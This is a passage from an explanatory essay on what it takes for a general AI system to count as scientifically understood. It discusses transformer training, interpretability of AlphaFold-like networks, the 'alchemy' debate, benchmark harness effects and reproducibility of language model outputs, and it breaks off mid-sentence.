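# When a General AI System Counts as Scientifically Understood

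## What general AI systems are made of and what is known about them

A general AI system is a computer program that performs well on many kinds of task, including tasks its builders did not have in mind. The best-known examples are the large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which translate, write code, answer questions and solve mathematical problems. Engineers train these systems by having a computer adjust a very large set of numbers until the program's output fits a body of examples. Training can succeed without anyone learning how the finished program works, so even a team with full access to a system that performs well may be unable to explain it.

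By one demanding standard, a general AI system is scientifically understood when people know how it works and can explain why it succeeds, and when others can rebuild it and build on what its makers learned. Applying this standard requires knowing what the system consists of, and a very small example contains nearly all the parts.

### A network that invents names

*microgpt*, published by the computer scientist Andrej Karpathy on 12 February 2026, presents a complete language model in 200 lines of Python. It is a minimal version of the kind of model behind ChatGPT. It is trained on about 32,000 first names and continues a name by assigning a probability to every possible next letter, given the letters so far. Language models work on tokens, which in large systems are mostly words or pieces of words. microgpt has 27 tokens: the 26 letters and one that marks where a name begins and ends.

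The program computes the probabilities with a neural network, a long formula of multiplications and additions with a few nonlinear steps in between. The network's behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called weights, or parameters. Microgpt has 4,192 of them, and Karpathy estimates that modern language models have hundreds of billions. The weights stay fixed after training, but the network's intermediate results, called activations, change with every input.

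The network's architecture is a transformer, as in all modern large language models. Suppose the network has received the letters "e", "m", "m" and has to predict the next letter of "emma". It looks up a list of 16 numbers for the latest letter in a table of weights and adds to it, number by number, a second list of 16 for the letter's position. A step called attention then brings in information from the earlier letters. From each letter's list, the network computes a query, a key and a value, which are also lists of numbers. It compares the current letter's query with the keys of all the letters so far and mixes their values in proportion to how well each key matches. Karpathy suggests that the query at the second "m" might amount to a search for recent vowels, which the key of the "e" would satisfy. A feed-forward layer then handles each position separately. It expands the 16 numbers to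 64, sets the negative ones to zero and contracts the result to 16 again. A last table of weights turns these into 27 scores, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities.

Older language networks processed text one word at a time and had to fit everything earlier into a fixed-size summary. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, give the example of a novel, whose early chapters such a network would compress or overwrite. A transformer takes in the whole sequence at once, so the computations for all positions can run in parallel during training. This made it practical to train on enormous quantities of text.

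Training starts from small random weights, which give every letter roughly the same probability. The program measures how bad this is with a single number, the loss. For each letter the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the letter that in fact came next. It is zero if the network was certain of the right letter, and about 3.3 (the logarithm of 27) if it spread its probability evenly. To lower the loss the program needs a gradient: for each weight, how much and in which direction the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. Karpathy's own illustration is the formula L = a × b + a, with a = 2 and b = 3. The gradient for a is 4, so raising a by 0.001 raises L by about 0.004. An algorithm called backpropagation works backwards from the loss by the chain rule of calculus and obtains the gradients for all the weights in one pass. Gradient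 descent then moves every weight a little way against its gradient:

new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient

(The program uses a refinement, Adam, which also averages over recent gradients.) Each step uses one name. After 1,000 steps, or about a minute on a laptop, the loss has fallen to around 2.37. The network initially gave the correct letter a probability of just under 4 per cent, and now gives it about 9 per cent, as a geometric mean. It has trained on only one in thirty-two of the names in the file by then, but it generates "kamon", "karai" and "vialan", which look much more like names than random strings of letters do.

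### From next-token prediction to a chatbot

Scaling this up changes the engineering much more than the algorithm. In a stage called pretraining, large developers train a network for months on thousands of processors, using trillions of tokens of web pages, books and code. The pretrained network completes documents, as microgpt completes names. It needs further training, called post-training, to reply to users.

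*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes every stage of training for a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, which released the data and code along with the weights. The models were pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens. They were then trained on 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and general knowledge, and on another 50 or 100 billion, depending on the model's size, to extend the length of text they can handle. Post-training began with supervised fine-tuning, which applies the same algorithm as pretraining to example conversations, followed by preference tuning on pairs of better and worse answers. In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the model generates answers, a scoring procedure rates them, and the update makes highly rated answers more probable.

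The team used one pretrained base to make a Think model that writes out long chains of reasoning before it answers, an Instruct model that answers directly, and an experimental series that skipped the first two steps of post-training. The larger Think model, with 32 billion weights, took about 56 days to train on a cluster of up to 1,024 processors. At two dollars per processor-hour, the cost comes to 2.75 million dollars, excluding the research behind the training recipe. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts Olmo 3's post-training data at 45 billion tokens, less than one per cent of the total, although post-training is what turns a model that completes documents into an assistant.

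A network by itself only produces tokens. To build an agent, developers surround the network with a program that carries out some of those tokens as commands, such as running code or searching for a page, and feeds the results back in as text. They also put standing instructions, called the system prompt, before every conversation. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (Nguyen, 2026) describes modern language models as natural-language interfaces to complex systems, with the models gaining the reliability of the tools they call. If an agent multiplies two large numbers correctly because it ran a calculator, an explanation that mentions only the network will be wrong.

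### Three things one might want to understand

"Understanding the system" can mean understanding the training recipe, the trained network or the deployed system. The training recipe consists of the architecture, data, objective and learning rule used to produce a network. The trained network is the architecture with the specific weights that training produced. The deployed system adds software, tools and instructions to that network.

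Even microgpt has a recipe, a trained network and a deployed system. The recipe is the training part of the 200 lines plus the file of names, and the trained network is a set of 4,192 numbers. The deployed system is a short loop that picks a letter at random according to the probabilities, feeds it back in, and stops at the end marker or after 16 tokens. The loop has its own setting, the temperature, and divides the scores by it before converting them to probabilities. At Karpathy's value of 0.5, a letter that the network rates twice as probable as another becomes four times as probable, so someone who studied only the weights would predict the wrong mix of names.

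Most of what people confidently know about general AI systems is how they are built and trained. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, observe that under 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognize objects, and that students who learn those lines come to understand them. Training then produces millions of weights. All of them can be inspected, yet Lillicrap and Kording knew of nobody who felt able to say how such a network tells a cat from a dog. Karpathy, by contrast, writes that the mechanism of his model is fully contained in its 200 lines of code, which is true of the arithmetic. But he also points out that the same code will learn to generate city names or short poems if those replace the names in its training data. Whatever makes one trained network produce names rather than poems must therefore be in the weights it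 learned from the data.

Karpathy says the network learns that names often start with a consonant and that "u" tends to follow "q". These are facts about the data. They don't show which of the 4,192 numbers carry the rule about "q", whether it is one rule or several overlapping ones, or whether the vowel search in "emma" ever takes place.

### Complexity or opacity

Developers write a neural network's architecture and learning rule, choose its objective, and hold its training data. They can record every weight, activation and gradient at every step of training, which is far better access than a biologist has to a cell. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) argues that the common description of neural networks as black boxes misplaces the difficulty of understanding them. It attributes that difficulty to complexity, because the ingredients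 interact nonlinearly across a vast number of variables and the data are hard to describe simply. The paper cites five lines of research as evidence that a theory is emerging, though most of its fourteen authors work on such a theory themselves.

The claim about access holds for developers. Outsiders have access only if the developer publishes the weights, and they have access to the training history only if the developer publishes much more. Having access to something also doesn't mean being familiar with it. A person reading five tokens a second without a break would need about 37,000 years to read the pretraining data of Olmo 3.

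Nguyen agrees that networks are structurally transparent but holds that the problem goes beyond complexity. Large collections of molecules are complex too, but chemists can describe them in terms of parts with well-defined properties. The features inside a network, meaning the patterns of activity that seem to stand for something, do not come with such properties, and it is often unclear whether a behaviour is due to individual neurons, interactions between layers, the course of training or the data. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because Simon and colleagues are mainly concerned with how a training recipe produces a network and with average quantities such as the loss, while Nguyen is concerned with interpreting the finished network. A theory that explained how training produces networks could still leave them much as hard to interpret as before.

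Keller and Eisenmann make a similar point using the work of the neuroscientist David Marr, who held in 1982 that fully understanding an information-processing system means knowing the problem it solves, the procedure it follows and the physical system that carries out that procedure. Researchers still fail to predict many of a language model's capabilities from its objective, data and architecture, even though all three of Marr's levels already seem to be known. Engineers specified the objective, the procedure is a series of matrix multiplications, and the hardware consists of logic gates. Knowledge at each level can evidently be exact but too far removed from the behaviour to explain it.

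### What "general" adds

In their Turing Award lecture, *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, Newell and Simon (1975) took general intelligent action to have the same scope as human action. On their account, a system capable of it can behave in ways that suit its ends and the demands of its environment in any real situation, within limits of speed and complexity. This is a demanding standard, and researchers have never agreed on a definition of intelligence that would settle which systems meet it. Nguyen lists features that vary by degree, including adaptability, planning and efficiency. For the question of whether a system is understood, it is enough to call the system general if it succeeds at many tasks that nobody specified in advance, which is a weaker requirement.

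Earlier networks were each trained for one task. A team that wanted a translator trained a network on pairs of sentences, so part of the explanation for its success was that it had been trained to translate. That explanation isn't available for models trained to predict the next token, because their training objective specifies neither translation nor arithmetic. Models trained this way on enough text still turned out to do both, along with much else. Explaining one ability leaves the others unexplained, and there is no complete list of them.

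"In advance" is a matter of degree, though. The Olmo team put instructions and worked reasoning into the data before post-training began, and aimed whole training stages at code and mathematics. Some of what looks like unplanned breadth in recent models is therefore planned, and only someone who can see the training recipe can tell which parts. Microgpt only generates names, so it is not a useful model of large systems in this respect.

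### The four-part standard

Applied to microgpt, the four conditions come apart quite clearly.

Knowing how a general AI system works means being able to say which parts of the trained network do what and how together they produce its behaviour, for instance what raises the probability of "u" after "q". Being able to print all the weights is not enough.

Explaining the network's success would mean saying why this recipe produces a network that does well on names that were not in its training data. Karpathy's short answer is that the optimizer nudges the weights until they capture the regularities of the data. This description is correct, but it would fit equally well if the loss had stopped at 2.8, so it does not yet explain why it reached 2.37.

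The condition that others can rebuild the system is easy to meet here because the data are public and the code fits in one file. An outsider could write a separate version from the description and check that the loss falls to about the same level. This condition is very hard to meet for a system that took months to train on thousands of processors with undisclosed data.

Others can build on a general AI system if what its makers learned carries over to new work. Lillicrap and Kording value recipes because people can use a compact description to make variants and predict what a change will do, whereas the weights alone are of little use beyond the task they already perform.

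This standard combines requirements from several fields, and no scientific body has adopted it. The requirement to know how a system works comes from the study of mechanisms in biology and neuroscience, and the requirement to explain why it succeeds comes from the mathematical theory of learning. The requirements that the system can be rebuilt and that results accumulate come from the experimental sciences generally. Nguyen's related proposal for AI has three criteria: reproducibility, predictability and explainability. It makes prediction a separate criterion, and it treats a body of knowledge that generates further work as the overall aim rather than a separate test.

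Newell and Simon's lecture was an early source for the view that computer science is an empirical discipline in which each new machine or program is an experiment. This fits present systems very well, since training a large network is an experiment in the same sense. Newell and Simon added that programs are not black boxes, because people designed them and can open them up. Nobody needs to build a hundred copies of a theorem-proving program, they said, to show statistically that it has too many possibilities to search, because reading the code and running it a few times will reveal the flaw. That argument relied on somebody having written the part of the program that determines its behavior. Nobody wrote the weights of a trained network, so an investigator who opens it up finds billions of numbers that no designer chose.

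Lillicrap and Kording would probably not accept the four-part standard as it stands, because it requires understanding the trained network as well as how it is built and trained. They suspect that a network trained on a complex task may have no compact description, and they advise focusing on architectures, objectives and learning rules. In their view, a field that had mastered these would already have the understanding worth having.

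## Building a working system and understanding it

Decades before Lillicrap and Kording, when people wrote AI programs by hand, David Marr thought that working programs often explained very little.

### Marr's two types of theory

Marr (1977), in *Artificial Intelligence*, split the solution to an information-processing problem into a theory of the computation (what has to be computed and why) and an algorithm (how to compute it). His example was the Fourier transform, an operation that breaks a signal such as a sound into pure frequencies. Mathematicians can define the operation and prove things about it without mentioning any machine. A computer and an optical device compute the same transform with different algorithms. Marr said that a problem that divides in this way has a Type 1 theory.

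Marr valued such theories because they last. Once someone has established one, nobody has to redo the work, and later researchers can use it like a theorem. A theory must do more than state the goal. "Take the opponent's king" defines success at chess, but it hardly describes the problem a chess player has to solve. He left it to researchers to judge whether a theory explains enough, much as mathematicians judge whether a theorem is substantial.

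Some problems may have no theory of this kind. If many processes act at once and all of them matter, the simplest description of what they do together may be the whole set of processes and their interactions. Marr called such an account a Type 2 theory and allowed for a spectrum between the two types.

Most AI programs of the time were Type 2 theories, which Marr doubted for two reasons. Getting any program to run takes many small decisions, which can obscure the few that matter. A working program therefore shows that its procedure is sufficient for the task, but it may still contain a simple theory that no one has identified. Failing to find such a theory also doesn't show that none exists. Marr concluded that a Type 2 program is interesting only if it performs well. He judged much of the field harshly because its programs offered neither a theory nor good performance.

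Marr warned that a clean theory can also predict correctly most of the time and still be the wrong kind of explanation. The vision scientist Béla Julesz proposed that people can tell two textures apart only if certain simple statistics of their light intensities differ. The idea fitted a lot of data, but Julesz himself found textures that differ in those statistics and still look alike. Marr's own account, a messy set of grouping processes, was less attractive but, in his view, closer to what happens.

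His advice was to work on problems that probably have Type 1 solutions. Partridge (2010), in *Levels of theory*, reads this as a proposal to limit AI research, at least at first. The builders of today's general systems did not limit their work this way. Their networks pass the performance test that the programs of the 1970s failed, but the worry about a buried theory applies more strongly to them, because no programmer can say which of the decisions in their weights matter.

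### What AlphaFold explained

Marr's example of a Type 2 problem was predicting how a protein folds. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular three-dimensional shape, and its function depends on that shape. Marr argued that only a few of the possible interactions along the chain are decisive at any moment, but most are decisive at some point during folding, so a theory that simplifies by leaving some of them out will fail. The most promising work he knew of simulated the amino acids, the surrounding water and random thermal motion in detail until the chain settled into a shape.

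Balasco, Esposito and Vitagliano (2025), in *Structural Biology in the AlphaFold Era*, recount why predicting a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence looked possible in principle but hopeless in practice. The biochemist Christian Anfinsen had shown that unfolded proteins can refold in a test tube, so the sequence must contain the information about the shape. But a chain of only 100 amino acids has at least 3²⁰⁰ (about 10⁹⁵) possible conformations, far too many to search.

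AlphaFold, a neural network from DeepMind, learned to predict protein shapes from structures that experimenters had worked out over six decades and from comparisons of related protein sequences. Its second version entered CASP14, the 2020 round of a blind contest in which teams predict unpublished structures. Its median error along the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 for the next best method. *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2* (Bouatta, Sorger and AlQuraishi, 2021) reports the organizers' announcement that DeepMind had "solved" the protein-folding problem.

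Balasco and colleagues divide that problem into three parts: what forces make the folded shape stable, how a chain reaches that shape so quickly, and how to predict the shape from the sequence. They judge AlphaFold to be close to solving only the last. *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction*, a 2021 commentary, agrees that much remains open, but treats the objection that a real solution would have to provide understanding as a matter of semantics.

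An experiment by Balasco and colleagues suggests that the issue is more than semantic. They took a small protein, Gβ1, in which earlier researchers had measured the effects of mutations at every position, and changed up to eight of its amino acids at once. In the laboratory, each of those changes could completely destabilize the protein by itself. AlphaFold still predicted a shape like the normal one. Anyone with a working theory of the forces involved would have predicted that the chain would not fold stably.

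Haemoglobin, the oxygen carrier in blood, gives a similar result. It consists of four chains that depend on one another and on an iron-bearing group called heme. Given a single chain and no heme, AlphaFold predicts the shape the chain has in the complete molecule. Balasco and colleagues argue that AlphaFold's insensitivity to stability has helped it succeed, because users want the shape of the working protein and get it even when the modelled chain would not keep that shape alone. The same insensitivity is a drawback for proteins that move. *The transformative impact of AI-enabled AlphaFold 3*, a 2026 review, reports that AlphaFold accurately predicts the closed state of the enzyme adenylate kinase but misses the open state, which the enzyme also needs.

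AlphaFold's predictions help explain how proteins work, since a biologist who has an enzyme's structure can often work out how it binds its target. The predictions also showed that sequences, together with the databases of known proteins, contain enough information to determine most structures. But they don't explain why a given sequence takes the shape it does. The linguist Noam Chomsky has made the same distinction for statistical models in general, between accurate prediction and insight into why things are as they are. Peter Norvig, a computer scientist, replied that engineering success is evidence of a good scientific model, though not proof. *A Reflection on Learning from Data* (Hammoudeh, Tedmori and Obeid, 2019) summarizes the exchange. The Gβ1 result shows how weak that evidence can be, because AlphaFold's accuracy on natural proteins did not indicate that it would fail to account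 for eight ruinous mutations.

*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) notes that AlphaFold does not explicitly derive structures from a compact symbolic theory of folding. Training might still have produced something in the network that amounts to part of one. In *Two Stages of Folding*, Lu, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) searched for it in three related networks: ESMFold, Boltz-1 and OpenFold (a faithful reimplementation of AlphaFold 2). The core of each network is a long series of processing blocks that update two sets of activations, one with an entry for every amino acid and one with an entry for every pair of amino acids.

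The team copied activations from a protein containing a hairpin, a strand that doubles back on itself, into the network's run on a protein with a helix in that place, and did the same in reverse. When they copied the entries for both single amino acids and pairs at every block, the copied motif appeared in about 40 per cent of roughly 10,000 trials. They then repeated the successful trials, copying at only one block each time. Copying the single entries worked only in the first few blocks, while copying the pair entries began to work around block 25 of 48.

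The early blocks passed on chemical information, in particular electric charge. When the researchers shifted the activations to represent two neighbouring helices as oppositely charged, the networks folded them into hairpins. Giving both strands of an existing hairpin the same charge pushed them about 10 ångströms further apart. In the late blocks, a linear formula could predict the distance between two amino acids from the activations with high accuracy.

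These results show that the networks use quantities a chemist would recognize. They cover two simple motifs, and the block-by-block findings come from the 40 per cent of cases in which copying worked. The three networks also share design elements that go back to AlphaFold 2, which may explain some of their agreement. The findings are compatible with those on Gβ1, because a network can use charge to choose between two shapes without estimating whether the chosen shape would be stable. The order of the blocks is also not the order in which a real chain folds. *Structure, Not Sequence* (2026) maps ESMFold's core as a circuit of named concepts and finds support in known biochemistry for about 73 per cent of the links. The other links could be errors in the map, shortcuts peculiar to the network or chemistry that nobody has described yet.

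Marr's guess about protein folding has held up so far, because the method that worked was a large program without a compact theory. But by his own reasoning, that doesn't prove the guess right, because a simpler theory may exist that neither the biologists nor the network's builders have found.

### The charge of alchemy

In December 2017 Ali Rahimi, a researcher at Google, accepted an award at NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, for a paper he had written with Benjamin Recht ten years earlier. In his speech, he said that machine learning had become alchemy. Researchers did not know why some algorithms worked and others failed, he said, and had no rigorous criteria for choosing one architecture over another. The audience applauded for 40 seconds, according to *AI researchers allege that machine learning is alchemy* (2018).

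In *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017), Rahimi and Recht clarified that they had used "alchemy" to mean a method that produces practical results, and not as an insult. They wanted more rigour, mainly through better experiments, like those a physicist runs to isolate one cause in a complicated system, and only secondarily through mathematics. They thought the field had come to treat beating benchmarks, or trying things until they work, as empirical science. They asked researchers to put more effort into justifying their methods without becoming less inventive.

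In one of Rahimi and Recht's examples, engineers change a network's architecture until the usual optimizer can train it. The network has then been selected to suit that optimizer, so one that reduces training error faster can do worse on new data. Someone who saw only the usual optimizer's success might think it was especially good at learning. Rahimi and Recht also withdrew one piece of evidence, a case in which a small change in rounding ruined a network's training, after a colleague traced the failure to a software bug that caused divisions by zero.

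Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks then at Facebook, replied within days. He called the comparison insulting and wrong in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*.

1. In the history of technology, people have almost always built working artifacts before anyone had the theory of them.
2. There is a reason for this order. Theorists prefer simple phenomena and take up a complex one only when it has practical importance.
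3. Insisting on theory first does damage. The field neglected neural networks for over ten years because nobody could guarantee that their training would converge, although they worked.
4. It is therefore wrong to condemn deep learning because theory has not yet caught up with practice.

LeCun wrote that the field needs a better understanding of its methods, and he told Rahimi to work on it. Hammoudeh and colleagues report that in a later lecture he defended trial and error as legitimate though inefficient, and again insisted that a theory is needed. People who cite his examples to show that a lack of theory is no defect are drawing a stronger conclusion than he did, and they need the further premise that going without a theory until one arrives does no harm.

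### Steam, flight and anesthesia

The steam engine, the best-known item on LeCun's list, came before thermodynamics, as he says. Thomas Newcomen's engine was pumping water out of an English coal mine in 1712, and James Watt patented his much more economical version in 1769. Sadi Carnot published the founding work of thermodynamics in 1824.

Carnot's work led to a limit that applies to every heat engine:

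maximum efficiency = 1 − (temperature of the cold side ÷ temperature of the hot side)

with both temperatures measured from absolute zero. An engine that takes in steam at 100 °C and releases heat at 30 °C can turn at most 19 per cent of the heat into work, whatever its design. Before Carnot, engineers could improve an engine without knowing how much improvement was left. Afterwards they knew that the way to raise the limit was to widen the gap between the temperatures. Rudolf Diesel started from Carnot's theory when he designed his engine in the 1890s, though the engine he finally built departed from it a good deal.

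LeCun compared Rahimi's complaint to criticizing Watt for not being Carnot. Watt's work also supports Rahimi and Recht's view. He measured how much steam a model of Newcomen's engine used, found that the engine wasted most of it reheating a cylinder that cold water had just cooled, and moved the cooling to a separate vessel. Measuring the steam was a simple experiment in the sense of the *Addendum*, and Watt did it without thermodynamics.

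Powered flight followed a similar course, but faster. Wilbur and Orville Wright's 1901 glider produced much less lift than they had expected from published tables, so they built a small wind tunnel and compared up to 200 wing shapes. They made their first powered flight on 17 December 1903. Mathematicians had written down the equations of fluid flow in the first half of the nineteenth century, but nobody could solve them for a wing. Martin Kutta and Nikolai Joukowski connected lift with the circulation of air around the wing between 1902 and 1906, and by 1919 Ludwig Prandtl had a theory that let designers calculate the lift and much of the drag of a wing from its shape before building it. Neural network researchers are in some respects where the Wrights were, because they have exact equations but cannot yet derive the behaviour of the whole network from them.

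General anesthesia, which isn't on LeCun's list, is the hardest case for anyone who expects a theory to follow eventually. The dentist William Morton demonstrated ether in Boston on 16 October 1846, and surgeons quickly adopted it. Around 1900 Hans Meyer and Charles Overton independently found that anesthetics are more potent the better they dissolve in fat. This rule let chemists estimate the strength of a new compound in advance, and for decades researchers took it as a sign that anesthetics act by dissolving in the fatty membranes of nerve cells. In 1984 Nicholas Franks and William Lieb showed that anesthetics also act on a protein when no membrane is present, and researchers turned to the receptors on nerve cells. They have since made mice much less sensitive to two common anesthetics by changing a single amino acid in one such receptor. After 180 years, there is still no complete account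 of how these drugs remove consciousness. Anesthesia became safe mainly through better monitoring, equipment and training.

LeCun's first premise holds in these cases, though it depends on which theory is paired with each technology. He pairs radio with information theory, which came later. But the theory of electromagnetic waves came before radio, and James Clerk Maxwell predicted the waves more than twenty years before Heinrich Hertz produced them. The list also includes only technologies that worked and were later explained by a theory, so it cannot show how often that happens.

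The further premise, that the lack of a theory does no harm in the meantime, is false for all three technologies. Engineers before Carnot did not know how far their engines were from the maximum possible efficiency. The Wrights had to test wing shapes one by one, and the fat-solubility rule misled researchers about where anesthetics act. In a passage quoted in Live Science's *Google AI Expert*, Rahimi wrote that the alchemists gave the world metallurgy and glassmaking but also believed that they could turn base metals into gold. Without a theory, they had no good way to tell which of their projects were hopeless. *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018) makes the same comparison with early cryptography, where designers often learned that a cipher was weak only when someone broke it.

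The lack of a theory is thus a defect, but not a reason for engineers to stop building, and LeCun and Rahimi would probably both accept this. They disagree about how much effort should go into developing a theory and how politely to ask for one. *Fundamental Components of Deep Learning* (Gavranović, 2024) compares the missing theory to modern chemical theory, which allowed chemists to predict new elements. Deep learning has no periodic table of architectures, and researchers cannot confidently predict new phenomena.

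### Feynman's blackboard

When the physicist Richard Feynman died in 1988, his blackboard had the sentence "What I cannot create, I do not understand" written on it. People in AI often quote it to support learning by building, and some take it to mean that whoever builds a system understands it.

Feynman's claim is that a person must be able to create something to understand it. This doesn't imply that whoever can create a thing understands it, and Newcomen and Morton are counterexamples to that converse. Even Feynman's claim is doubtful if "create" means physical manufacture, since astronomers understand a good deal about stars but cannot make them.

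By "create", Feynman probably meant working out a result for oneself, step by step, since his blackboard also carried a reminder to know how to solve every problem that has been solved. On that reading, the team that trains a network has created its training recipe but not the network's way of solving a problem, which no one on the team could derive.

### One network, two scores

A result from September 2026 shows how much a builder can learn from a system's success without learning what caused it. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games that come without instructions, so a player has to work out both the rules and the goal. ARC Prize, which made the games, tested them on about 500 members of the public, and people can solve all of them. A system's score depends on how many actions it needs compared with a human baseline.

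On 3 September ARC Prize published results for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives a best score of 62.7 per cent with one harness and 99.9 per cent with another. A harness is the software that feeds a model its tasks and manages its memory. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes the model saves. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's own memory features, which preserve the model's private reasoning between requests and condense long conversations (compaction). ARC Prize ran both harnesses at six reasoning-effort settings, which control how much the model reasons before it acts.

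| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The 62.7 per cent figure shows what Astra can do under the same conditions as other models, so it is the one to use when comparing Astra with competitors. Several news outlets instead compared the 99.9 per cent with the 7.8 per cent that OpenAI's earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored in the standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that TNW's own coverage had done the same. The 99.9 per cent shows that Astra, together with OpenAI's memory features, can learn nearly all of these games about as efficiently as people do. The two headline figures also come from different effort settings. The gap between the two harnesses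 is 45 points when both use "high" effort and 36 when both use "max".

The network was the same in both cases, so the harness caused the gap. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how such a gap can arise. In July OpenAI found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, so GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out each game afresh at every move. With retained reasoning and compaction, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. OpenAI gives one score for both changes together, as ARC Prize does for Astra, so how much each contributes is unclear. Removing the parts of a system one at a time, as Rahimi and his co-authors recommended in 2018, would answer that question.

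Neither score explains why Astra does so well once its memory is intact. Sol with the same two features reached only 38.3 per cent, on a different set of games, so most of Astra's advantage presumably comes from the network and its training. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits years of work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment, but does not say what each contributed. Astra may have practised on similar games or learned a general way of exploring unfamiliar ones, and the scores fit either explanation. In the Standard harness, Astra also did twice as well with no reasoning effort as with low effort, which ARC Prize does not explain.

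The notes that Astra kept in the Standard harness look like more direct evidence. It wrote down objects, rules and plans in its own compact algebraic shorthand, such as the lengths of a game's moving parts and the order in which to change them. The notes show what information it carried from one move to the next, but not how the network arrived at the rules or whether it relied on anything else. With the Provider Adapter, where Astra scored highest, part of what it carried forward was private reasoning that ARC Prize could not see.

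## Reproducibility: rerunning and rebuilding a system

ARC Prize could test GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses because OpenAI let it send requests to the model. It could not have trained a second Astra to check whether the same methods produce the same scores, because OpenAI does not share the training recipe. Access like ARC Prize's is not enough to meet the four-part standard, which requires that people outside the original team be able to rebuild the system.

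Some scientific fields have used "reproducibility" and "replicability" in opposite senses. The US National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) defines reproducibility as obtaining consistent results from the same input data, with the same code, methods and conditions of analysis. This checks the computation. Replicability means obtaining consistent results across studies that ask the same scientific question but each collect their own data, which checks whether the conclusion holds beyond the original data. A failure to replicate may mean that the first study was wrong, but it can also lead to a discovery, such as a condition that nobody knew was important.

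Reproducibility covers rerunning a trained network on the same test, repeating its training with the original code and data, and reanalysing published measurements. For example, researchers refitted the Chinchilla scaling law, an influential formula for how large to make a model, and got different numbers. Rebuilding is harder to classify. A team that rebuilds a system independently produces an equivalent one from whatever the makers have disclosed, and often has to find its own data. This resembles replication, but replication is defined for studies, and a language model is a product. A team can, however, replicate a claim about the model, such as the claim that reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers is enough to make a network write long chains of reasoning. The team might confirm that claim with a smaller network and different problems, and end up with a system much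 weaker than the original.

### Why the same prompt can give different answers

On most commercial services, the same prompt can produce different text each time, even when users set the temperature to zero. That setting makes the program always take the most probable token instead of choosing one at random. The rest is arithmetic, so in principle the text should always be the same, and rerunning a model should be easy for anyone who has the weights.

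Differences between reruns can begin with rounding, which can make a sum depend on the order of addition. Computers store most numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits. Suppose a machine keeps three digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. Working from the left, it gets 100.4, rounds it to 100, then adds the second 0.4 and rounds to 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8 and then 100.8, which it rounds to 101. Real machines keep more digits but have the same problem. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* gives an example in Python: (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. Near 10²⁰, the numbers that Python can store are more than 16,000 apart, so adding 0.1 changes nothing.

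Every score that a language model computes is the result of many long sums, and the order of addition can change from one request to the next:

1. The server collects requests from several users and runs them through the network together, as a batch. The size of the batch depends on how many people are using the service at that moment.
2. The routines that carry out the arithmetic, called kernels, divide up the work in whatever way is fastest for a batch of that size. For a small batch, a kernel may cut each long sum into pieces to keep more of the processor busy, and then add up the partial results.
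3. The kernel thus adds the same numbers in a different order, and the scores of the candidate tokens change slightly in their last digits.
4. The top candidate usually stays on top. If two candidates are almost tied, the change can reverse their order.
5. The model reads each chosen token as part of its input for the next one, so after one different token the two texts can diverge completely.

The variation comes from changes in the number of other people's requests, which a user can neither see nor control. Given exactly the same batch, the network produces exactly the same numbers. Many engineers instead attribute the variation to the thousands of threads that processors run at once, which finish in an unpredictable order and so change the order of addition. *Batch-Invariant Kernels* calls this account mostly wrong, following an analysis that Horace He and colleagues at the AI company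 Thinking Machines Lab published in September 2025. They pointed out that a typical pass through a language model contains hardly any operations whose result depends on which thread finishes first.

To measure the effect, He and colleagues sent a large open model, Qwen3-235B, the same request about Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero. They got 80 different texts. All 1,000 agreed for the first 102 tokens, up to Feynman's date of birth. Then 992 gave his birthplace as Queens, New York, and the other eight gave it as New York City. The team then rewrote the kernels for the three operations that add up long lists of numbers, so that each adds in the same order whatever the batch size. With the new kernels, all 1,000 texts were identical. Morph's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2026) reports the same two results and a slowdown of about 34 per cent for full determinism.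 In He and colleagues' own speed test, on a smaller model, the time rose from 26 to 42 seconds.

Whoever runs the servers can therefore make outputs exactly repeatable, though the system will run more slowly. This makes debugging easier and lets a second laboratory check that it gets exactly the reported output. It doesn't affect whether the output is right, and getting a thousand identical texts about Feynman instead of eighty different ones doesn't make them easier to explain.

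### DeepSeek-R1 and its reproductions

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. R1 is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download the weights, but the company has not released the training data or the full training code. In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe applying reinforcement learning directly to DeepSeek-V3-Base, a pretrained network with 671 billion weights. During training, the resulting model's score on AIME 2024, a set of 30 problems from an American high-school mathematics contest, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. This model is called R1-Zero.

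For each training question the network writes 16 answers, and a program gives each answer a reward, in the simplest case 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The method then compares each answer with the rest of its group:

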